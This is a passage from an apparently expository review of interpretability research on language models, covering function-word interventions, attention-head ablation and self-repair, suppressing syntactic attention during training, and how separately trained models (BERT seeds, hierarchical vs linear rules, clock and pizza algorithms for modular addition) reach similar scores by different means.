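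The comparison with 60.7% is less exact than the one in the formula. Training minimizes prediction error, so a model trained on altered text should in theory predict that text at least as well as a model trained on other text. But training does not directly maximize accuracy on BLiMP, so the models trained without function words may not score highest on sentences without them. One of the two parts in the calculation above could therefore be negative.

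### Replacing function words

Replacing a function word with another word avoids some of the problems of both deletion and masking. The sentence keeps its length, the content words stay in place, and every position can attend to the others as usual.

Yang and colleagues could reuse their altered test sentences for this, for example by giving the natural English models the ones with shuffled function words, such as "brian thought since rebecca until criticizing him". All the words occur in these models' training data, and function words are still in the usual places. If accuracy fell about as much as it does under deletion, the identity of the function words would account for most of the effect. If it fell much less, their presence or the spacing they provide would matter more. Giving the same models the version with displaced function words would test how much position matters.

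Such sentences are still ungrammatical, so substitution only reduces the problem of unfamiliar input. More careful replacements could reduce it further. For example, changing "was" to "is" keeps the sentence grammatical and preserves the word's category, while changing it to "of" does neither. A model that uses function words to recognize types of phrases should be almost unaffected by the first change but perform worse after the second.

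The enlarged inventory allows a clean test of this kind. Swapping "blat" for another of the ten invented words that replace "that" changes the word but keeps its grammatical role and approximate frequency. If the models' answers stayed the same, the models would have learned to treat the ten words alike. If accuracy fell, they would depend on particular words and not only on the category.

### From the cue to the algorithm

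Deletion and masking both remove all 116 function words at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show which words mattered. Removing only some of them would help narrow this down. For the pair about Brian, one could delete "that" and keep "was", then do the reverse. If the model chose "himself" only when "that" was deleted, it would probably depend on the word that introduces the clause. Deleting "that" should then do little harm to pairs in which the choice between "him" and "himself" does not depend on where a clause begins.

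Even this would not show how the model uses the cue. One model might use "that" to identify the start of a clause and search the words after it for the referent of "himself". Another might have learned only that "himself" is unlikely when a woman's name comes directly after "that". Both models answer the original pair correctly but could fail when "that" is missing.

A new pair of sentences with all their function words could distinguish the two models. One is "brian thought that rebecca's brother was criticizing himself", and the other is the same except that it ends in "herself". The first model should choose "himself", because the brother is the one criticizing, while the second should choose "herself", because "rebecca" still comes directly after "that".

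## Disabling heads, and suppressing them during training

Yang and colleagues removed function words but disabled no heads, so their results do not show that the function heads contribute to grammatical accuracy. A model trained on natural English could lose accuracy without function words because other heads, which the probe never ranked first, depend on them. To test whether the function heads contribute, one would leave the sentences intact, disable those heads and measure accuracy on BLiMP again.

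### What replaces the head's output

A head adds a vector at each position in the sentence. To disable the head, researchers replace this vector, and the result can depend on what they replace it with: zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over many sentences (mean ablation), or its output on another sentence (resampling).

Suppose a model has to continue "the dog" with "barks" and "the dogs" with "bark". Its margin is the log-probability of "barks" minus that of "bark", so it should be positive after "the dog" and negative after "the dogs". In this invented example, the head and the rest of the model each simply add a number to the margin:

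| Head and sentence | Head adds | Rest adds | Intact margin | Zero | Mean | Resampled from the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant head, "the dog" | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant head, "the dogs" | 3 | −4 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Informative head, "the dog" | 4 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Informative head, "the dogs" | 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The constant head carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Zeroing it still cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the rest of the model has adjusted to the 3 that the head always adds. Mean ablation and resampling leave every answer unchanged. The informative head carries the information about the subject. Zeroing this head makes the model always answer "bark", mean ablation makes it score both verbs equally, and resampling makes it get both answers wrong.

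Real heads may well resemble the constant one. A head that attends mostly to an attention sink can add nearly the same vector in every sentence, and later layers may depend on that vector. If zeroing a function head hurt a model but mean ablation did not, the head would probably not be passing on information about the function words in each sentence.

Each method can also disrupt the model beyond removing the head's contribution. Replacing the head's output with zeros may put the model in an internal state that never occurred in training, just as deleting function words can produce sentences unlike those in training. An average output can be just as unfamiliar if the head normally produces one of two very different vectors. A resampled output is one the head does produce, but it may carry wrong information, which can cause errors in addition to those caused by losing the correct output.

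### Disabling heads one at a time

Aoyama and Wilcox disabled single heads in two small GPT-2 models and three sizes of Pythia to explain why the models' fit to human reading times declines after its early peak. Two kinds of specialized head appear around the time of the peak. Syntactic heads link words to the words they depend on. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If such heads cause the decline, disabling them should improve the fit more than disabling other heads.

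Aoyama and Wilcox measured how syntactic or inductive each head was and how much the fit changed without it, then correlated the two across all the heads in a model. They did this for five checkpoints of each of the five models, four collections of reading data and both kinds of head, giving 200 correlations. Pythia 70M behaved as predicted after 2 billion tokens of training. On one collection of eye-tracking data, the more inductive a head was, the more the fit improved without it (r = 0.7 across 48 heads). But in the GPT-2 models, the correlation for induction heads was mostly negative. For syntactic heads, it was mostly positive in the GPT-2 models and generally negative in Pythia. More than half of the checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that they could not attribute the decline to specific heads.

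They also write that none of the correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. This is hard to reconcile with their own example. By the ordinary test, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads has a p-value below 0.0000001, far under the corrected threshold of 0.00025 for 200 tests. The reversal of signs between the two model families is a better reason for their conclusion. If they had studied only Pythia 70M on that one collection, they would have reported a clear effect of induction heads.

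The results concern the fit to reading times, so they don't show which heads matter for grammar. The same design could easily be used to test that, though. For each of the 144 heads in one of Yang and colleagues' models, one could plot the function attention score against the loss of accuracy on BLiMP when that head is disabled. If function heads are responsible for grammatical accuracy, disabling the heads with the highest scores should cause the largest losses in all three training runs.

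### Comparing selected components with random ones

As with deleted words, the damage from disabling selected components means little unless it is compared with the damage from disabling random ones. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) made this comparison in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. They asked whether models use different components for ordinary ("hierarchical") grammar than for artificial ("linear") rules that count words. One linear rule puts "doesn't" in fifth position, which makes "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" correct and "a woman reads a chapter doesn't" incorrect.

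Six models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters saw ten labeled examples of a rule and then had to answer "Yes" or "No" to a new sentence. There were three hierarchical and three linear grammars in each of English, Italian and Japanese. To find the components behind the answers, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues considered every single number in the output vectors of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. These units are much smaller than heads. They estimated how much the answer would change if a unit took the value it has on the sentence's counterpart (the incorrect version of a correct sentence, or the reverse):

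$$\text{effect of } z \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\,(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ is the unit's value on the sentence, $z'$ is its value on the counterpart, and $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the wrong and the right answer. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly with $z$, but it covers all units with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

They took the top 1% of units for each grammar and combined them into a hierarchical set and a linear set of equal size. Then they ran the task again with one set replaced by its average values, and did the same with a random set that had as many units in each layer. These are the p-values for the differences between the resulting losses of accuracy:

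| Test sentences | Hierarchical set against linear set | Hierarchical set against random | Linear set against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, hierarchical | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
| English, linear | 0.73 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Italian, hierarchical | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Italian, linear | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Japanese, hierarchical | 0.01 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Japanese, linear | 0.06 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

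On hierarchical sentences, disabling the hierarchical set does clearly more harm than disabling the linear set in all three languages. On linear sentences, the difference between the two sets is never significant. In English, disabling either set does more harm than disabling random units, so the models seem to use the "hierarchical" units for the counting rules too. The ablations therefore support a one-sided specialization, a weaker claim than the "disjoint" mechanisms in the paper's title. Llama 2 and the smallest model did not show even this one-sided pattern.

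Part of the asymmetry may come from the starting scores. Averaged over the six models, accuracy in English was about 84% on the hierarchical grammars and 63% on the linear ones, where the models therefore had much less accuracy to lose.

The test sentences also don't establish what the hierarchical units respond to. Each incorrect hierarchical sentence swaps the last two words of a correct one, so in English it always ends in a determiner, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could answer correctly by checking whether the last word is "a" or "the", which requires no knowledge of hierarchy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the experiments with invented words to rule out sensitivity to familiar vocabulary, and found that many of the same units mattered. But their examples, such as "a wug ungos the snorfle", keep the function words, so the overlap may show only that the units respond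 to "the" in the wrong place.

### Turning heads up instead of off

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, come closest to the experiment needed for the function heads, because they looked for heads by their effect and then tested them on BLiMP. To find the heads, they used a form of resampling. The sentence can end after "The man knows who the teacher liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". They copied one head's output from the run with "who" into the run with "that", or the reverse, and measured how much the prediction changed. A head that carries the relevant information should change it considerably.

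In Pythia 1B, the same three heads in layers 7 and 9 stood out in seven constructions of this type, from questions to relative clauses, and in 20 natural sentences. For negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever", the important components differed between constructions.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, using only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens. A factor of 1 leaves a head unchanged and a factor of 0 would be zero ablation, so a factor of 0.8 slightly weakens the head. On sentences with question words and gaps, accuracy mostly rose with the factor, or stayed the same where it was already near its maximum. On one set, however, accuracy was higher at 0.8 than at 1.

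Testing on new sentences is a strength of this design, since heads selected on one template could fail on others. But accuracy also improved in other parts of BLiMP, including binding, quantifiers and agreement across an intervening noun. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the three heads capture hierarchical structure in general, but scaling up almost any active head in the middle layers might also help this model. They report no runs with other heads scaled by the same factors, and they ran each experiment once, so the results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

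A single random control would not have settled it either. Suppose five of a model's 144 heads matter for a task and the others don't. A random choice of three heads includes at least one of the five with a probability of

$$1 - \frac{139 \cdot 138 \cdot 137}{144 \cdot 143 \cdot 142} \approx 0.10$$

About nine in ten random choices of heads would have no effect, and the tenth might do as much harm as the selected heads. If a researcher draws one random control for each of three training runs, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them contains an important head. The control's effect would then seem to vary a lot between seeds, when the variation came only from which heads were drawn.

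It is better to draw many random sets of heads for each model and see where the selected heads rank. If disabling them causes a larger loss than disabling any of 19 random sets, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 random sets, it is 0.01. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because damage to an early layer affects everything after it. For function heads, the researcher also needs to choose the winning head on half of a sub-phenomenon's sentence pairs and measure the effect of disabling it on the other half, so that chance features of the sentences used to choose it don't also inflate its measured effect.

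### Why a head can matter without showing an effect

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examined how models determine the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The study compared the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences with people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. These distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in Pythia 14M and 52% in Pythia 410M.

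Rivière and Trott then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and whose attention to it grew during training along with the model's performance. In the smaller model, one head gave that word 76% of its attention on average. But the word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that attends to the previous word would show the same pattern. To check for this, they inserted words between the two, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", among other tests. The heads in the smaller model did poorly on these tests, while several in the larger model kept attending to the right word.

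Disabling the selected heads made both models worse, but it affected the smaller one more, even though the larger model's heads looked more like genuine specialists. One reason may be that Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 14M only 24, so the larger model can spread the same work over many more heads. Another may be self-repair, in which later components compensate for the disabled one.

In self-repair, a later head can take over the work of a disabled one. Suppose head A in layer 3 copies the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Head B in layer 5 could do the same, but its query depends on the vector at that position. When the subject's number is already there, B attends to something else. If a researcher disables A, the number is missing, so B's query changes, and B attends to the subject and copies the number. The model still chooses the right verb. The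 experiment therefore measures the small difference between a model that uses A and one that uses B, not what A contributes in an undisturbed run.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described such backup heads in GPT-2, using a task in which the model must decide whether Mary or John gets the drink. A year later, McGrath and colleagues named the wider phenomenon the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

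Some compensation happens without a backup head, because a transformer rescales its vectors to a standard length before it uses them. For example, a final vector might have a component of 4 in the direction that favors the right verb, 3 of which come from head A, and a component of 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the useful component is 0.8. Without A, the useful component is 1 and the length is about 3.16, so the useful component after rescaling is about 0.32. If the length had stayed at 5, it would have been 0.2. Rescaling alone has made up for about a fifth of the loss.

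Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing two versions of an ablation. In one, they remove the head's own contribution to the final vector but hold every later component to its output from the intact run. In the other, they let the later components respond:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{loss with later components held fixed} - \text{loss with later components free}$$

For example, a model may prefer the right verb by a margin of 1.0. Removing a head might lower the margin by 1.5 if everything else is held fixed, which would make the answer wrong, but by only 0.4 if the later layers can adjust. Self-repair is then 1.1, and accuracy does not change.

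Aoyama and Wilcox used a partial version of this comparison. In their main analysis, they disabled a head and forced the model to reuse the attention weights recorded from an intact run. This would stop head B in the example from shifting its attention to the subject, though later layers could still respond in other ways. They got similar results when they let the later attention weights change, so backup heads of this kind probably had little effect in their models.

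A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing. For example, one of Sharma and colleagues' agreement models failed only when they blocked attention from the verb to the subject in both layers, so testing one layer would have understated how much the model depends on that link. Testing pairs of heads would uncover many such cases, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and sometimes three or more heads can replace one another. In practice, researchers have to disable whole groups, such as all the heads that score highest on at least one sub-phenomenon, and compare each group with random groups of the same size.

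Disabling a head can also lead researchers to overestimate its importance. Chen and colleagues point out that a head may have been useful early in training and then become vestigial, like the human tailbone. Later parts of the network may still be adjusted for its output, perhaps only to cancel it. Disabling the head would then cause errors even though it no longer contributes to the right answers.

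### Suppressing syntactic attention while a model learns

Because of such problems, Chen and colleagues changed attention during training instead of afterwards. They trained BERT from scratch on books and Wikipedia and added a term to its training objective that depends on attention between grammatically linked words:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

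$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h,l} a^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l} a^{(h,l)}_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary error in predicting hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on $x_i$ according to an automatic parser. For each linked pair, $\gamma$ takes the largest attention weight that any of the 144 heads gives in each direction and adds the two. For example, if the largest weight from "dog" to "the" is 0.6 and the largest from "the" to "dog" is 0.3, $\gamma$ is 0.9. To reduce the total error, training lowers these weights when $\lambda$ is positive and raises them when it is negative. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 to suppress syntactic attention.

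The penalty counts only the strongest head. Once that head's weight drops below another's, the penalty shifts to the other head, so no head can specialize in grammatical links for long. But many heads could each give a grammatical neighbor a small weight and keep the penalty low. The penalty therefore limits specialized heads more than it limits the flow of information between linked words.

The results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows. The margins are standard errors, and the last column is an average over GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

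| Syntactic attention | Prediction error | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 |

Suppression lowered accuracy on BLiMP by seven points and seems to have affected grammar in particular. Prediction error also rose, so the drop might simply reflect a worse language model overall. However, the models rewarded for syntactic attention had even higher prediction error and lost no accuracy on BLiMP, which is evidence against that explanation.

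Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their averages support a weaker claim. Ordinary models scored 24 points above chance and the suppressed ones 17 points above it, so about 70% of the advantage over guessing remained without specialized syntactic heads. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of the lost abilities. They mark the seven-point difference as significant, but the rounded averages and standard errors give a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. The unrounded numbers may well bring it under 0.05, though with only three runs the margin would be small.

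The order of events during training is stronger evidence. In ordinary runs, syntactic attention rose abruptly, and accuracy on BLiMP started to climb shortly afterwards. When Chen and colleagues shifted the rise in syntactic attention by lifting the penalty at different times, BLiMP accuracy still improved after it. If an unrelated process that happened to start at about the same time had caused the improvement, the improvement would not have shifted with the rise in attention.

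Aoyama and Wilcox later applied a similar penalty to GPT-2 models with two layers of eight heads. A penalty of 0.01 prevented syntactic attention from developing, while with a penalty of 0.001 it rose briefly and then faded. From the point in training when syntactic attention would normally have appeared, the unpenalized model scored highest on BLiMP and the model with the strongest penalty scored lowest. This extends the finding to models that process text from left to right, like those of Yang and colleagues. The same penalty tended to improve the fit to human reading times, so whether suppressing syntactic attention improves a model's results depends on the test.

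Neither experiment quite isolates syntax. Grammatically linked words are often neighbors, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive factor may be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. A useful control would penalize attention between words that are just as close together but not grammatically linked. If this also lowered accuracy on BLiMP by seven points, the original drop would have little to do with syntax.

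### What the suppressed models learned instead

With syntactic attention suppressed, BERT's prediction error began to drop sharply after about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. For a while, the suppressed models had lower error than ordinarily trained ones. Chen and colleagues infer that an alternative strategy competes with syntactic attention and develops faster without it.

The paper describes this strategy as using the general content of a longer stretch of text. To test the idea, the researchers hid one word in text segments of various lengths and measured how much probability the model gave to the right word. The suppressed models improved on the longest segments first and on shorter ones later. Their attention also depended less on distance, so the nearest words no longer received most of it. The paper is inconsistent about how concentrated this attention was. The main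 text reports a higher entropy than in the ordinary models, while a figure caption reports a lower one. According to both passages, however, a few tokens received most of the attention.

This is the clearest case so far of models trained on the same text learning two different ways to predict words. However, the models' scores are not equal. They were also trained on different objectives, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce the alternative.

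The effect of suppression depended heavily on its timing. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps, models developed it sooner and more strongly than ordinary ones. Their prediction error was also slightly lower, but this advantage disappeared with longer training. When suppression lasted much longer, syntactic attention never rose abruptly, even after the penalty ended. Models did worst when the penalty ended just as the alternative strategy was emerging, scoring lowest on BLiMP in every category except ellipsis.

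### Variation between ordinary training runs

Across 25 publicly released BERT models that differ only in their seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and either accuracy on BLiMP or prediction error. One might expect such a correlation if syntactic attention helps a model with grammar.

The statistics they give are peculiar. They report an $R^2$ of −317 for BLiMP and −2821 for prediction error. $R^2$ compares a prediction's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

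$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

A value of −317 means that the total squared error was 318 times that from guessing the average. A straight line fitted to the same data cannot do worse than the average, so its $R^2$ is never below zero. Perhaps the calculation treated the attention score as the predicted accuracy. These numbers do not measure correlation, so the claim depends on the scatter plots.

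Twenty-five runs are also too few to exclude a moderate relationship. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about 31% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 85 runs. The central study has only three runs per condition, so a correlation across its seeds would be almost no evidence of a relationship.

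The effect of suppression would be compatible even with a true correlation of zero. All 25 models developed syntactic attention, and if a model needs a certain amount of it but gains nothing from more, differences above that threshold will not affect scores. When Chen and colleagues rewarded syntactic attention, accuracy on BLiMP began to rise before the attention had reached its final level, which is a hint of such a threshold. Similarly, function heads could be useful even though some of Yang and colleagues' natural English models have more concentrated function heads than others with no obvious benefit.

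### Needed for learning and needed at test time

Suppressing heads during training and ablating them afterwards can lead to different conclusions about the same heads. Chen and colleagues mention an example from Ranadive and colleagues, who studied neurons that respond selectively to one class of input and found that networks needed this selectivity only briefly, early in training. Removing it only after training would have suggested that it had never mattered.

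Conversely, a trained model may fail when a head is disabled, even though the same architecture could have learned to do without it. Something similar can happen with models retrained on text without function words.

Yang and colleagues' altered versions of English are themselves an intervention during training, but on the text and not on the heads. The 12-point gap between the models trained with and without function words shows that function words help a model learn, or at least help it with the test sentences. It leaves open whether the model needs specialized heads to benefit from them. A variant of Chen and colleagues' penalty could test this on natural English, with $F$ again standing for the set of function words:

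$$L(x) = L_{\text{LM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j < i,\; x_j \in F} \max_{h,l} a^{(h,l)}_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is GPT-2's ordinary prediction error. The text would still contain every function word, but no head could give any of them much attention. In a control group, the same penalty would apply to attention to an equal number of content words at similar distances.

If accuracy stayed close to 72.7%, models could learn as much grammar without concentrated function heads. Disabling those heads in the ordinary models might still lower their scores considerably. Training on natural English could then produce equally accurate models that depend on different components, as the first version of the study claimed for models trained on different texts.

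## Comparing separately trained models with similar scores

The best evidence that models can reach the same score in different ways comes from experiments on tasks other than the one Yang and colleagues studied. Some use many more training runs, and others use tasks simple enough for researchers to try to reconstruct a model's whole algorithm. Several also show how much separately trained models have in common.

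### Similar accuracy on one test, different accuracy on another

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times. In each run they started from the same trained BERT, added a small classifier and trained both to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

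All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same collection. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples, so even comparing individual answers would have shown little difference between them.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which models score poorly if they rely on words the two sentences share. The accuracies below are for pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would give 50%.

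| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
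| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On average the models scored below chance on all five types, so they usually treated shared words as evidence that the second sentence follows from the first. The best models were only modestly above chance, and every model failed on the passive sentences. The models seem to have differed in how strongly they relied on word overlap, and none had fully learned the syntax.

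A general bias against answering that one sentence follows from another would also raise these scores. That bias is unlikely to explain all the variation between models, because every model was right at least 93% of the time on pairs with the same kind of overlap where the second sentence does follow from the first.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data allow many equally good solutions, and that small random differences in training determine which one a model reaches. They suspect that the models would have varied even more if each run had started from a separately trained BERT. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later sorted the 100 models by whether one can move from one model's weights to another's without passing through much worse models. This gave essentially the same two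 groups as sorting them by accuracy on the misleading pairs. The two groups are therefore separate solutions in a mathematical sense, but this does not show what steps the models in either group carry out.

*The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) describes an earlier case with an artificial symbol-replacement task. McCoy and colleagues report that the paper's 50 networks consistently scored above 99% on familiar kinds of sequence, but their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on the most variable of the other tests.

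### Hierarchical and linear rules

More recent experiments with left-to-right transformers have shown an even sharper split. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data.

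The rules conflict in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule produces "does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on such sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. Both score 100% on sentences like those in training.

Besides the questions, the training data could contain statements that the model had to repeat. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained models on each version with the same 50 seeds. All the models scored 100% on sentences like those in their training data. When none of the statements had a clause interrupting the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had one, the models strongly favored that rule.

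With a mixture, the outcome depended on the seed. When about 10% of the examples favored the linear rule, almost all the runs that settled ended near either 0% or 100% on the conflicting sentences. Other runs never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between consecutive saved versions of a model, 2,000 training steps apart. A model that scores 20%, 90%, 30% and 80% in a row has an average change of 60 points, though its accuracy on familiar sentences may stay at 100%. In such a run, when training stops can determine which rule the model appears to follow.

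The researchers found a similar pattern when models had to put verbs into the present tense, making them agree with either the subject or the nearest noun. They also varied the number of distinct sentence structures in the training data. With few structures, models tended to memorize individual patterns, and with an intermediate number they were often unstable.

A split between 0% and 100% leaves little doubt that two models use different cues. It is weaker evidence about their algorithms, since two models that both score 100% could find the main clause by different steps. The language also had only 72 words, and the researchers had removed the questions that would have ruled out the linear rule. Natural English contains more evidence against such shortcuts. Equally strong evidence about function words would require test sentences in which the function words point to one answer and other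 cues, such as word order, point to another.

### One sum, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition and tried to reconstruct the algorithms the networks had learned. In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. The paper used numbers from 0 to 58, but the same arithmetic works on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

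In both algorithms, the network first gives each number a position on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, neighboring numbers are 30° apart. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(300^\circ + 90^\circ) = 0.50 \cdot 0 - (-0.87) \cdot 1 = 0.87$$

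$$\sin(300^\circ + 90^\circ) = 0.50 \cdot 1 + (-0.87) \cdot 0 = 0.50$$

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, the position of the number 1.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two positions instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the center, either at 15° or on the opposite side at 195°. Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is also 30° after a full turn. The network therefore has to double the angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, which are easy to compute for neurons that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues give, the new coordinates are

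$$\frac{|0.50 + 0|}{2} - \frac{|-0.87 + 1|}{2} = 0.18$$

$$\frac{|0.50 + 0.13| - |0.50 - 0.13|}{2\sqrt{2}} = 0.09$$

where 0.50 and 0.13 are the sums of the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at about 27°, closer to the position of 1 than to that of any other number. Real networks use a more complicated combination of terms.

Both algorithms give 1 the highest score, but the scores have different sizes. If $w$ is the angle between neighboring numbers, the score for a possible answer $c$ is

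$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It depends on the difference between the two numbers, as three sums with the same answer illustrate:

| Sum | Difference | Clock's score for "1" | Pizza's score for "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
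| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the center, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the answers 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

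### Measurements that separate clock from pizza

The networks Zhong and colleagues compared answered all the tested sums correctly, so accuracy cannot separate the two algorithms. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, is based on a network's score for the right answer. It is the average spread of this score among pairs of numbers with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the two numbers almost completely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for a network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

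A high value is weaker evidence for a clock than a low value is for a pizza. In a perfect clock, the right answer would always get the same score, so the measure would be zero divided by zero. The 0.85 therefore reflects irregularities in the scores that have little to do with the difference between the two numbers. So Zhong and colleagues treat a low value as the decisive sign of a pizza, and use another measure to rule out a clock.

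That other measure compares how the scores respond to a small change in each number's position. A pizza uses only the sum of the positions, so changing either one has the same effect. A clock multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving 10 depends on where 3 is. The network with fixed attention scored 99% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33%, where 100% means the two effects always point in the same direction.

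Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. For individual circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75%.

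Unlike the rules in Qin and colleagues' experiments, these algorithms depended on more than the seed. Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the mix of fixed and ordinary attention in their networks and found a fairly abrupt switch from pizzas, which dominated when the attention was mostly fixed, to clocks, which dominated when it was mostly ordinary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. This shows that networks with different architectures can solve a task differently, which is less surprising than a difference between two runs of the same network.

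### Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which limits the answer to 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is in both lists.

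A network that uses several circles does something similar, though less exactly. Each circle gives high scores to a group of answers, and only the right answer scores high on every circle. McCracken and colleagues show mathematically that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and they found about that many in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention.

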